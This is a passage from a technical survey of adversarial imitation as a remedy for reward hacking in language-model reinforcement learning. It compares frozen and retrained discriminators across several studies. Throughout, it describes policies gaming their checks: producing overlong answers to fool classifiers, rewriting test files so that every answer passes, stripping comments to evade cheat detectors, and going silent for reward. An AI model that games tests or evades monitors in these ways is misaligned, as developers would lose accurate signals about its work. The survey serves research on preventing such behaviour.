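The KL penalty does not rule this out. To calculate the divergence, rank all possible outputs by score and let u be the fraction that score lower than a given output. For a single random draw, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n draws, the density of u is n · u^(n−1), so the log-ratio is log n + (n − 1) · log u. The average of log u under this density is −1/n, which gives

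KL(best-of-n ‖ reference) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 100,000, the divergence is 11.5 − 1, or about 10.5 nats, and it is smaller if some outputs have tied scores. That is only slightly more than the smaller budget in the silent-teacher experiment, which was 10 nats.

Improving the classifier gives only limited protection. If a developer makes fooling outputs ten times rarer, a search needs ten times as many samples to have the same chance of finding one, but its divergence rises by only 2.3 nats. Even if one output in a billion fools the classifier, the divergence is only about 20 nats.

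The extra sampling is an obstacle for best-of-n, since drawing a billion samples per answer would take a huge amount of compute. Reinforcement learning can often avoid that much sampling because it does not need to draw the final exploit from the original model. Suppose a classifier gives slightly better scores to slightly longer answers. The first updates make the policy's answers a little longer, its next batch of samples then includes some that are longer still, and training reinforces those. After enough updates, the policy may routinely produce answers that the original model would almost never have given. By then its answers are also far from the classifier's training data, so little constrains the scores they receive.

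A policy can pass the classifier without becoming more human. In *Residuals of Humanity*, Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026) optimized a model against a text detector and found that high pass rates came with shorter, simpler and less varied text.

### Frozen and co-trained discriminators compared

The alternative to freezing the discriminator is co-training, in which developers keep retraining it on the policy's latest outputs. Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) compared the two directly in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They were studying distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. Their teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and they had access only to its text. In their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation, the discriminator separates the student's answers from GPT-5-Chat's rather than from human ones. The training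 pressure is the same either way, but one model's answers are probably more uniform than those of many people, so the results may not carry over fully to human text.

The students were five open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For training data, the researchers took 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and obtained GPT-5-Chat's answer to each. The discriminator started as a copy of the student, with an added layer that gives each answer a single score. It learned to score the teacher's answer above the student's answer to the same prompt, using the loss

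−log σ(score of teacher's answer − score of student's answer)

where σ is the function that converts log-odds to a probability. During reinforcement learning, the student's reward was the discriminator's score for its answer. The KL penalty was very light, with a β of 0.001.

In the version with a frozen discriminator, the student first trained for one pass on the teacher's answers. The researchers then held the student fixed, trained the discriminator on its outputs for two passes, froze the discriminator and started reinforcement learning. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the discriminator. Its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens, while GPT-5-Chat's averaged 329 on the main test set. Poor preparation is not an obvious explanation, since the discriminator had trained on this same student's outputs.

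In the co-trained version, the student and discriminator warmed up together for one pass and then trained against each other for two. Ye and colleagues report that training stayed stable for thousands of steps, with no sign of reward hacking. Their standard schedule has about 2,400 steps, about 1,600 of them adversarial. That is several times longer than the frozen discriminator lasted, but still short as evidence of lasting protection.

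With GPT-4o as judge, the co-trained 14-billion-parameter student scored an average of 52.1 on the main test set. The same model trained only to copy the teacher's answers scored 50.6, and the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7. Human annotators also preferred the co-trained students more than half the time in almost all comparisons.

But answer length drifted here as well. The 14-billion-parameter student's average rose from 322 tokens before training to 439, a third longer than the teacher's. The researchers chose which saved version of each model to evaluate partly by whether its answers had an acceptable length, so the published averages may understate the drift. Retraining seems to have reduced a runaway exploit to a moderate bias toward longer answers.

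### A discriminator simple enough to inspect

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) made a similar comparison with a much simpler discriminator. GPT-5.1, not humans, wrote the 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. The discriminator received only eight numbers about each answer, covering its length, its mix of topics, and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A logistic regression combined these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products into a score. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model already trained on the demonstrations.

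The researchers tracked the discriminator's AUC, which here is the probability that it scores a random demonstration as more expert-like than a random policy answer. An AUC of 1 means the discriminator separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 means it can't separate them at all. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also compared each trained policy's answers with those of the original Qwen model.

| Result | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
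|---|---|---|
| Average answer length during training | rises from 574 to 1,480 tokens | stays near 648 tokens |
| AUC | falls to 0.076 | near 0.54 |
| Wins against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Wins when length is not a feature | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The policy won 79.0% of its comparisons before any reinforcement learning, so optimizing against the frozen discriminator made it considerably worse. An AUC of 0.076 is worse than chance and means that the classifier rated the policy's answer as more expert-like than a real demonstration about 92% of the time.

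The discriminator was simple enough for Wiliński and colleagues to find the cause. Its coefficients for length and squared length were both positive. These may have fit the original samples reasonably well, although the demonstrations averaged only 532 tokens. But a positive squared term keeps raising the score at lengths far beyond those in the data. Refitting corrected this because the new policy samples included the overlong answers. Damani and colleagues also found a length shortcut in story writing.

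Without the length feature, freezing did almost no harm. In this experiment, a developer who had known about the shortcut in advance could have removed it and safely kept the discriminator frozen. That is feasible with eight named features, but a neural discriminator that reads whole texts may have many shortcuts, and its developers would have to guess which ones the policy will find. The gap between the frozen and refitted versions was also much smaller when the policy had not trained on the demonstrations first, with the frozen version winning 67.0% and the refitted one 72.1%.

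The same failure occurs when the fixed judge scores correctness instead of resemblance. *Cooper* (2025) trained a policy on math problems against a static reward model. Around step 120, the policy's test accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% while its average reward jumped to nearly 1. When the researchers updated the reward model during training, reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy finished at 58.05%. This prevented the collapse, but final accuracy was little higher than the static version's before it collapsed. Stopping early might have worked almost as well, but to know when to stop, developers need a trustworthy measure of performance that is separate from the reward, and none is readily available for human-likeness.

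### Why some fixed classifiers held

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several fixed classifiers as penalties on a coding agent, with mixed results. The agent, Qwen3-8B, received a reward for passing visible tests, minus ten times a classifier's estimated probability that its solution cheated. A typical cheat recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. The classifiers separate cheating from honest code, both written by AI, so they are not discriminators of human behavior, but they face the same pressure from the policy. Without a penalty, cheats made up 82–91% of passing solutions.

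One of the classifiers judged code by its word frequencies. It worked well at first, and only about 5% of passing solutions to unseen problems were cheats during the first 120 steps. By step 240, its AUC on the policy's own passing solutions had dropped from 0.96 to 0.14. Over the second 120 steps, 46% of passing solutions in training were cheats, and the classifier gave 339 of those 344 cheats a probability of cheating below one half. In part of the original data, 93% of cheating solutions named the trick in a comment, but most of the new cheats had no comments. The cheating was concentrated in a few of the eight training runs that continued this long, so evasion was not inevitable within 240 steps.

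Other fixed classifiers lasted longer. One used 22 features of the code, including its structure and whether it contained the expected outputs. Between steps 140 and 240, this classifier had an AUC of 0.98 and held cheating to 1.2% of passing solutions. Classifiers that used the model's internal activations kept the rate below 1% in the final stage of training, up to step 360.

This is probably because some evidence is harder to remove. A policy can delete its comments and still cheat the same way, but a program that prints memorized answers has to contain them in some form, so a classifier that looks for them is harder to evade. Evasion is still possible, since a classifier using only seven features of this type let through 10.5% in the first 120 steps. Jiang and colleagues note that they did not test attacks designed to defeat a particular detector, and a few hundred steps is a short trial.

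A fixed classifier can also harm training without being fooled. One penalty used a classifier that read the model's internal state after the model was asked about its honesty. The classifier continued to rank cheats above honest solutions, but it gave honest code fairly high cheating scores too. When the penalty was multiplied by ten, the penalty for honest code could exceed the reward for passing the tests. The share of attempts that contained no code at all rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360. Like the silent teacher, the policy had apparently learned that doing nothing gave the highest reward. With a version of the classifier trained on more complete labels, the policy kept far more of its honest solutions.

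For human behavior, the most useful features would likewise be those that a policy cannot remove without giving up the inhuman behavior. Blank turns are a good example, because a teacher cannot hide them without saying something, while wording and length are poor ones. But a classifier only learns to use a feature if its training data contain enough examples, and a discriminator frozen before the policy starts leaving turns blank will have had almost no blank turns in its training data.

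## How does adversarial imitation keep the discriminator up to date?

Adversarial imitation retrains the discriminator throughout reinforcement learning, so once a policy relies on an exploit, its own outputs supply the examples that a frozen discriminator lacks. The usual loop has five steps:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts.
2. The discriminator trains on these answers and on human answers to the same prompts.
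3. A fixed formula turns the discriminator's score for each policy answer into a reward, often combined with a reward for the task itself.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.
5. The updated policy answers a new batch, and the loop repeats.

Damani and colleagues call their version VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). Each batch has 128 prompts with eight answers to each, and training favors the answers that score above the average for their prompt. VARL calculates the rewards just before it updates the discriminator, so the discriminator is always one step behind the policy.

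The loop comes from the generative adversarial networks that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. In an image generator, the discriminator's error signal can flow back into the generator and indicate how to change each pixel. The signal can't flow back this way through text, because choosing a token is an all-or-nothing step. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* that the solution is to treat the discriminator's score as a reward. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon had done this in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), where a policy learned to act from an expert's demonstrations and the discriminator judged pairs of situations and actions.

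### Where the ideal game ends

With an ideal discriminator, the average training score for one human output and one policy output is

2 · JS(human, policy) − log 4

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their equal mixture. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it never exceeds log 2. The policy is trained to lower the discriminator's score, so it does best by copying people exactly, which leaves D at 0.5 for every output.

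Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the game reaches this point if the discriminator becomes ideal after every change to the generator and each change then improves the generator's objective. They assumed that the generator can represent any distribution and that its probabilities can be adjusted directly. In practice, training adjusts the networks' weights, and the discriminator gets only a few updates between changes to the generator.

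Real training also has a limited number of human samples, which makes an unlimited discriminator harmful. It could memorize the 25,000 human stories in VARL's training set and reject everything else, including new stories by people. Wu and colleagues may have seen a mild form of this with GAPT, their system for accompanying a live melody with chords. When their discriminator received the melody as well as the chords, the accompaniment became less varied and less harmonious. They suspect the discriminator was memorizing particular pairs of melodies and chords.

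Adding a task reward moves the endpoint. Suppose the policy maximizes its task reward plus α times the discriminator's log-odds. With an ideal discriminator, the average log-odds equal −KL(policy ‖ human), so the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to

h(y) · exp(reward(y) / α)

This is the formula for training with a KL penalty, with the true human distribution h in place of the reference model. An output that no human would produce therefore keeps a probability of zero, whatever probability the reference model assigns it. This makes adversarial imitation attractive in theory as a safeguard, but the result depends on an ideal discriminator and on this particular reward.

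### How the reward formula sets the divergence

Other formulas lead the policy to minimize other divergences. The table gives the reward from an ideal discriminator in three cases.

| Reward | Divergence | Policy does it a million times as often as people | Equally often | People do it a million times as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log D − log(1 − D) | KL(policy ‖ human) | −13.8 | 0 | 13.8 |
| −log(1 − D) | Jensen–Shannon | 0.000001 | 0.69 | 13.8 |
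| D | Vincze–Le Cam | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.999999 |

Ho and Ermon used −log(1 − D), as do Wu and colleagues, while Damani and colleagues use D. The Vincze–Le Cam divergence is Σ (h − p)² / (h + p), which lies between 0 and 2. With an ideal discriminator, the policy's average D is ½ minus a quarter of this divergence, so raising one lowers the other. (Strictly, each policy update holds the discriminator fixed and so follows the slope of a related measure, the KL divergence of the human distribution from the half-and-half mixture. Both measures are zero only when the policy matches people.)

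Both D and −log(1 − D) give very inhuman outputs a reward near zero, but −log(1 − D) has no upper limit. If the discriminator mistakenly gives an exploit a D of 0.9999, the exploit gets a reward of 9.2 under −log(1 − D), about 13 times that of an ordinary humanlike answer with a D of 0.5. Under D, its reward is only twice as large. A few huge rewards can also dominate a batch and make the updates erratic.

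Damani and colleagues have another reason to avoid the log-odds. VARL multiplies the discriminator's reward by 1 if an answer passes the task's tests and by 0 if it fails. The log-odds are negative on average whenever the policy's behavior differs from people's, so with them as the reward, passing more tests could lower the total.

A bounded reward can deter inhuman behavior only to a limited extent. If the task reward and D are added, an exploit that passes the tests earns at least 1, however inhuman it is, while a humanlike failure earns about 0.5. Multiplying them removes this advantage, since a passing answer with a D near zero earns almost nothing.

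A bounded reward formula can still work poorly. Chirra and colleagues had a language model propose and refine 200 reward formulas, and tested them by training agents on a simplified version of Space Invaders. The best was ½ · D · (1 + tanh ℓ), where ℓ is the log-odds. Like D, it stays between 0 and 1, but it falls toward 0 much faster as the imitation gets worse. At log-odds of −2, which were typical of nearly random play, D is still 0.12, while the new formula gives 0.002. D did worst in a comparison of three bounded formulas on the same game.

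### How an exploit rises and falls

Suppose a VARL policy finds an exploit that passes the tests and appears in one output in 10,000. Only about one batch in ten contains it. When it appears, it gets a higher reward than the failed answers to the same prompt, so training makes it more common. At a rate of 1%, a batch contains about ten examples. The discriminator trains on one randomly chosen answer per prompt, so its training data includes about one of them. By the time the rate reaches 30%, its training data includes 38 examples from a single batch, and almost none of the human answers contain the exploit. The discriminator's score D for the exploit drops, which lowers the exploit's reward, and honest answers to the same prompts start to get higher rewards than the exploit.

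Damani and colleagues saw a pattern like this on an arithmetic task in which the model could rewrite its own tests. Cheating rose around step 30 and soon fell back to near zero. They hypothesize that the discriminator's response caused the fall. Plotting the discriminator's scores for the cheating answers at each step would test this.

The exploit may not disappear completely. Suppose honest attempts earn an average of 0.1, because they look human (D = 0.5) but pass the tests only 20% of the time. An exploit that always passes earns D, so with an ideal discriminator it earns more than honest attempts until the policy uses it nine times as often as people do. If honest attempts pass only 1% of the time, that threshold rises to about 200 times the human rate. VARL's reward therefore allows more unusual behavior on harder tasks, although the ideal discriminator would still eliminate anything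 people never do.

The correction also needs enough examples. VARL's training on the arithmetic task is one pass through 15,000 prompts, or about 120,000 outputs. An exploit that the policy uses once in a million outputs would probably never appear, so the discriminator would have no examples of it to learn from. Even when an exploit is more common, the policy has to use it repeatedly before the discriminator learns to penalize it.

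Finally, the discriminator can detect an exploit only if the exploit is visible in its input. In VARL's two coding tasks, Damani and colleagues remove the model's written reasoning before passing the output to the discriminator. GAPT's discriminator receives the chords without the melody, so a separate reward has to cover whether the two fit together. Hiding information can keep out superficial cues, as VARL's compressed story descriptions do, but it also prevents the discriminator from detecting misbehavior in whatever is hidden.

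### When the discriminator becomes too strong

A discriminator can become so accurate that it scores every policy output near zero. The policy then earns almost the same reward for its better and worse imitations. The main remedy is to slow the discriminator's training.

GAPT updates its discriminator once for every five policy updates during the first 200 steps. After this warm-up, it updates the discriminator only when the policy's average discriminator reward over the last three steps exceeds 1.0, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63. Over 1,000 policy updates, GAPT updated the discriminator 40 times during the warm-up and 27 times afterward (about once every 30 policy updates), so the policy trained against a fixed discriminator most of the time.

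VARL first trains the discriminator alone for 20 warm-up steps, so that the policy does not start by learning from arbitrary scores. After that, the discriminator trains only when its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80%.

These rules keep training stable, but both rely on averages, which can hide a new exploit. Under VARL's rule, a discriminator that classifies 85% of a batch correctly does not train, even if one exploit accounts for all its mistakes. Under GAPT's rule, if ordinary outputs receive a reward of 0.7, an exploit found in 5% of outputs would need a reward of about 6.7 to trigger an update. A developer concerned about safety might add a second trigger, for example updating the discriminator when a few outputs receive unusually high combined rewards.

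GAPT also uses label smoothing, which trains the discriminator toward less extreme targets than 0 and 1. This discourages overconfidence but also compresses the scores. With targets of 0.05 and 0.95, for example, even the ideal log-odds stay within about 2.9 nats of zero. The discriminator could still detect a silent teacher, but its score could not reflect that silence is a million times as common in the policy as among people.

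### Forgetting and cycling

A discriminator that trains only on the latest outputs can lose its ability to detect exploits that the policy has stopped using. The policy can then return to an old exploit until the discriminator relearns it, and then switch to another. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) reports this behavior in a policy that cycled through a fixed set of strategies for fooling the discriminator.

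The remedy is a replay buffer, a store of old outputs that the discriminator keeps training on. VARL has two buffers, and each supplies half of the discriminator's policy examples. One holds recent outputs, and the other holds a random sample of all the outputs so far that passed the tests. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues similarly found in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that the largest possible buffers worked best in simulated control tasks.

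With a buffer, the discriminator compares people with a mixture of present and past policies, so an abandoned exploit can keep its low score. Suppose an exploit appeared in half of all outputs for 20 steps and then vanished. After 1,000 steps, it makes up 1% of the long-term buffer, or 0.5% of the discriminator's policy examples. If people produce it once in 100,000 outputs, the ideal D is still only 0.002. Without the buffer, D would climb back toward 1 as the exploit's rate in the current policy approached zero. The protection weakens as the buffer fills with newer material, and a brief or rare exploit may leave too few examples to keep its score low.

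### A judge that reasons

Cai and colleagues' method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), replaces the classifier with a language model that writes out its reasoning before deciding. This critic is given an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, without labels, and must either identify the expert's or declare a tie. The same network serves as both critic and policy, so the critic's ability can grow along with the policy's.

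On math problems, the critic receives a reward of 1 for identifying the expert, 0.55 for declaring a tie and 0 for a mistake, so it does best to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% confident. The policy receives 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. Without the tie option, a critic facing two equally good answers would have to guess, and the policy's rewards would be random. After about 150 steps, the critic declared a tie about 70% of the time.

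Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time while training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on math problems.

| Version | Accuracy (each ±1.8 or 1.9) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate networks for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic does not reason | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

The smaller gaps could be noise, but the training records clearly explain the two largest. Without written reasoning, the critic always output a tie, so the policy had nothing to learn from. Without a replay buffer, the critic's reward began to swing wildly after about 300 steps, and the critic also ended up outputting ties. Both versions scored about the same as a model trained only to copy the expert answers, which scored 35.7%. A model trained with an automatic answer checker scored 50.9%.

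RARO also worked on poetry, with human poets as the experts. Poems by a 7-billion-parameter model trained with RARO beat the human originals in 25.0% of comparisons judged by GPT-5, against 5.9% for a model trained only to copy. But the rewards kept oscillating even with the replay buffer. The critic's preferences could also change greatly during training, and Cai and colleagues found it hard to extract a stable set of standards from its written explanations.

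A reasoning critic might recognize an exploit that a simple classifier would miss, such as an answer that sounds expert but evades the question. The critic is less useful for measuring how unusual an answer is, because a tie earns 0.6 whether experts give such answers often or never. A policy and critic with the same weights may also share blind spots.

### What large comparisons found

Researchers have proposed many variants of adversarial imitation, usually testing each with its own settings. In 2021, Orsini and colleagues compared more than 50 design choices by training over 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks, such as walking and hammering a nail, none of which involved text.

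Some findings support limiting the discriminator. Without other safeguards, its best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. The harder tasks also needed regularization, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. Common techniques such as dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, worked nearly as well as those designed for adversarial training. Starting with a policy that already copied the expert helped little, because updates based on untrained networks quickly made the policy worse.

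Orsini and colleagues also found that a reward formula can succeed for reasons unrelated to imitation. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so an agent collects more of it by prolonging an episode. In tasks where good performance means lasting longer, such as walking without falling, this formula did much better than the others. The advantage disappeared once they corrected for episode length.

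The best settings also depended on whether humans or machines produced the demonstrations. On the two tasks with both kinds, smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and more regularization worked better with human demonstrations. The log-odds reward worked best with machine demonstrations, and −log(1 − D) worked best with human ones. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a bounded divergence helps when the agent cannot match the demonstrations exactly. For example, the human recordings varied in length, while the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps. Two tasks are limited evidence, but they are a reason for caution about methods tested only on demonstrations produced by other AI systems.

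### Why the approach left text and came back

Wu and colleagues write that adversarial training had its heyday from 2014 to 2020, when it improved generators of images, audio and text, and that it mostly fell out of favor once large language models arrived. It remained in use longer for control tasks. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) reviews adversarial methods published as late as 2024.

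For text, the likely explanation is that next-token prediction was simpler and worked better. It gives a model a clear error signal at every position, and its results kept improving as models and datasets grew. Adversarial text generators such as SeqGAN (2017) had to learn by reinforcement from an unstable discriminator's scores, and there was little reason to use this harder method when next-token prediction already produced fluent text.

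By 2025 the case for adversarial imitation was stronger. Developers were already using reinforcement learning on language models and faced reward hacking, which more text prediction would not solve. A capable language model could also serve as the starting point for the discriminator. The added training time per step had become modest, with each RARO step taking 15% to 32% longer than a step with an automatic answer checker, although RARO needed more steps.

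## Has a continually retrained discriminator stopped reward hacking?

A continually retrained discriminator has stopped reward hacking in small experiments. The clearest case is VARL, which Damani and colleagues at MIT published in July 2026. On a task with a flawed test, VARL cut cheating to 1%, while the same model cheated more than 96% of the time under every KL penalty they tried. But the cheating was easy to spot and the training was short, so this is much weaker evidence about a strong optimizer.

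Damani and colleagues tried VARL, which multiplies the task reward by the discriminator's score D, on three tasks.

| Task | Policy | Training and test examples | Demonstrations | Change with VARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22,000 and 500 | Human fixes | Accuracy from 50% to 65% |
| Writing stories | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 25,000 and 200 | Human stories from Reddit | Win rate against human stories from 2% to 22% |
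| Arithmetic with editable tests | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 15,000 and 800 | Solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini | True accuracy from 20% to 60% |

They compared VARL with reinforcement learning on the task reward alone, reinforcement learning on the discriminator's score alone, and plain imitation, in which the model only learns to predict the demonstrations.

### Bug fixes and stories

The bug-fixing examples are programs that people submitted to programming competitions, each with a human correction. Ordinary reinforcement learning was about as accurate as VARL, but it tended to rewrite the whole program despite instructions in the prompt not to. VARL's edits were about as small as the human corrections. In one example, a Python program sorted its input incorrectly and used the wrong symbol for powers. Plain imitation corrected the symbol but left the sorting error. Ordinary reinforcement learning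 replaced the entire program and still got the answer wrong. VARL corrected both errors and changed almost nothing else.

Rewriting a program is a good example of behavior that the tests reward but people rarely show, although it isn't really cheating, since the new program may work. The discriminator discouraged it without anyone writing a rule about edit size. Training on the discriminator's score alone also produced small edits but did not improve accuracy. Apparently it is much easier to learn from examples what a human fix looks like than how to make a fix correct.

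For stories, the task reward came from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which compared each story with a human one and chose the better. Damani and colleagues then evaluated the trained policies with a stronger judge, GPT-5.5, and a different prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning won slightly more often than VARL, but its stories were oddly uniform. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none of the stories from people or the other methods. VARL's stories stayed closer to the human ones on 15 features such as genre, tone and pacing.

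This is better evidence about human-likeness than about reward hacking. GPT-5.5 also slightly preferred the ominous stories, so their appeal was not limited to the judge used in training. VARL's own stories still won only 22% of their comparisons with human ones, with a margin of error of about 6 points for the 200 test prompts.

VARL's story discriminator received compressed descriptions covering plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full text instead, it relied heavily on length. The policy's stories then swung between long and short during training, and the task reward was lower. A plausible explanation is that each network kept adapting to the other. If the policy's stories are too short, the discriminator learns to reward length, the policy overshoots, and the retrained discriminator then rewards brevity, none of which teaches the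 policy to write better.

The descriptions also have a weakness, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote them and served as the training judge. If Gemini mistook a story for original, the story could win the comparison and also get a flattering description, which would hide the mistake from the discriminator.

### The arithmetic task

The third task, from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), is the most direct test of reward hacking. The model receives a few numbers and must combine them to reach a target. It also receives two Python files, one for its solution and one that tests the solution, and must return both. It should leave the test file unchanged, but it can cheat by rewriting that file so that every answer passes.

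The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning soon stopped doing the arithmetic and rewrote the tests. The model trained with VARL learned to search for solutions. When it had to make 56 from 2, 29 and 54, it tried about a dozen combinations before finding 54/2 + 29. Its true accuracy nearly matched that of a model trained directly on the true reward, which Damani and colleagues included as an upper benchmark. Plain imitation and the discriminator alone led to little cheating but hardly improved accuracy.

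The burst of cheating around step 30 in VARL's run was brief, whereas in the ordinary run cheating took over.

### Why the KL penalty failed here

Damani and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning with KL weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. They attribute the KL penalty's failure to prevent cheating to the fact that KL divergence adds up differences token by token, while cheating is a property of the whole output. A rewritten test file can reuse most of the reference model's usual tokens and phrases, so it receives only a small penalty.

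The weights were also very small. Cheating raises the reward from 0 to 1, so at a weight of 0.01, a policy would have to move 100 nats from the reference model before the penalty canceled the gain. The actual distance was probably tiny, because the reference had learned from demonstrations, 10% of which contained cheating. If it had learned that rate exactly, a policy that always cheated in the same ways would be only log 10, or 2.3 nats, away.

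The experiment does not rule out that a KL penalty could stop this exploit. A weight of 0.2 or more might have worked, but it might also have impaired learning, as *The Persona Hierarchy Model* found on coding tasks. The same paper tested a more selective penalty, which compares the policy with the initial model's default persona. This penalty suppressed hacking even under the prompt used in training.

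### Demonstrations that contain cheating

OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the arithmetic demonstrations, so this discriminator learned to recognize departures from another AI system's behavior rather than from human behavior. It treated all the demonstrations as good examples, including the 10% that cheated. Khalifa and colleagues found a much lower cheating rate, about 1.2%, in the demonstrations they collected from o4-mini, and noticed that the model sometimes cheated when it could not find a correct solution.

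With such demonstrations, an ideal discriminator would not eliminate cheating. Suppose honest attempts pass 60% of the time and cheating always passes. Under VARL's reward, cheating then pays better than honest work until it makes up about 21% of the policy's passing outputs. At that point the two earn the same:

cheating: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.21) ≈ 0.32

honest attempt: 0.6 × 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.79) ≈ 0.32

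The measured rate was 1%, so the real discriminator penalized cheating more than an ideal one would. There are several possible reasons. The policy's rewritten tests may have looked different from o4-mini's. VARL's long-term replay buffer also kept examples from the burst around step 30, which would have made cheating look more typical of the policy than it was by then. And a policy that has almost stopped cheating rarely produces a cheat for training to reinforce, even if cheating would earn a higher reward. Damani and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations. If the last one is right, the low rate depended partly on how that run happened to go, and another run could end up with more cheating.

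The measurement may also miss some reward hacking. Damani and colleagues describe the true reward as the result of running the model's solution file against the original test file, but the solution file also contains the target number. A model that replaced the target with an easier one could pass the original tests and count as honest, unless the software first restored the original target.

Khalifa and colleagues avoid this by checking answers against the original problem. When they trained the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, all of its hacks changed the target. A 7-billion-parameter model that had first learned from o4-mini's demonstrations nearly always rewrote the test file instead. VARL's policy had also learned from such demonstrations, so the 1% figure is probably about right, but checking for altered targets would show whether it is.

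### Simpler remedies for the same exploit

Methods other than a discriminator can also prevent cheating on this task. A cheating model has to edit something it should have left alone, so a program can catch it by comparing the returned files with the originals. Khalifa and colleagues tested penalties based on this idea on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The penalties brought cheating below 20% while true accuracy kept improving.

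Removing every cheating example from the demonstrations worked even better. The cheating rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and true accuracy reached about 78%, the highest of any version. Instructions not to touch the tests also reduced cheating, but they badly hurt true accuracy, which fell to zero with the stricter wording.

Only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning alone learned to use the exploit. One was the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that Damani and colleagues used in VARL, so they at least chose a susceptible model.

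Developers can use a discriminator without describing the exploit beforehand. This helps little if comparing files would reveal the exploit, but it matters a lot when developers do not know what to look for. The discriminator is also harder to test in that situation, because researchers need an independent way to recognize the cheating it missed.

### Adding rewards instead of multiplying them

Damani and colleagues also tried adding the discriminator's score to the test result. This made little difference on bug fixing. Small edits look more human than large ones, so the score rises gradually as edits shrink. There was also no easy way to pass the tests without fixing the program.

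On the arithmetic task, adding the discriminator's score D to the task reward worked substantially worse, because a cheat that the discriminator detects still earns 1 for passing. Early in training, an honest attempt passes about 20% of the time and has a D of about 0.5, so it earns only about 0.7 on average.

Doubling the discriminator's weight in the sum would raise the honest attempt's score to 1.2 and reverse the ranking. Damani and colleagues report only the equal weighting, and prefer multiplication partly because it has no weight to tune. But multiplication gives every failed output zero reward, so VARL cannot discourage strange behavior in failed outputs. A failed bug fix that also deleted the user's files would earn the same as an ordinary failed fix.

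### Repetitive chords

The exploit was different in GAPT, the music system that Wu and colleagues first posted in November 2025. GAPT has to choose each chord without knowing which melody notes come next, and its task reward comes from models that score how well the chords fit the melody. When trained with reinforcement learning on this reward alone, it kept repeating a few safe chords, and the result was harmonious but dull. A rule against playing the same chord more than four times in a row did not prevent this, presumably because a policy can alternate between two chords.

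Wu and colleagues measured harmony as the share of time in which the melody note belonged to the chord being played. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct patterns in a set of outputs. They tested each system on melodies held back from its training collections and on melodies from a collection that none of the accompaniment systems had trained on.

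| System | Harmony | Diversity | Harmony, new collection | Diversity, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords, an earlier system | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| GAPT without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| The original chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. Over three training runs, diversity on the test melodies averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it, and the runs varied by about 1 to 1.5 points. The gain in harmony was small enough to be chance. Wu and colleagues got a similar result with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, where adding the discriminator raised diversity from 16.9 to 26.6. When a second trained model improvised the melody, GAPT scored 12.9 for diversity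 and the version without a discriminator scored 5.7.

Every version trained by reinforcement learning in the main comparison had a KL penalty, and the repetition still appeared. Wu and colleagues conclude that the penalty was not enough in this setting. As in VARL's comparison, the penalty's weight was small, at 0.001. The reference model was also unusual because it could see the whole melody in advance. It was chosen because earlier work had found that the usual reference, the policy's own starting point, did not train a good live accompanist.

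Twelve experienced musicians then played with GAPT, ReaLchords and the imitation-only model, without knowing which was which. GAPT had the highest average ratings for how quickly it adapted, how much control the musicians felt and how well the chords matched the melody. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for the first two, but not for the third. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords."

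That is encouraging, because it shows that the difference matters to people, not only to an automatic score. But the musicians did not play with the version of GAPT that lacked a discriminator. ReaLchords also differs from GAPT in other ways, since it trained on one collection of songs instead of three and without GAPT's bonus for varied output. The simulations are therefore better evidence for the discriminator itself.

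### An exploit that the discriminator did not stop

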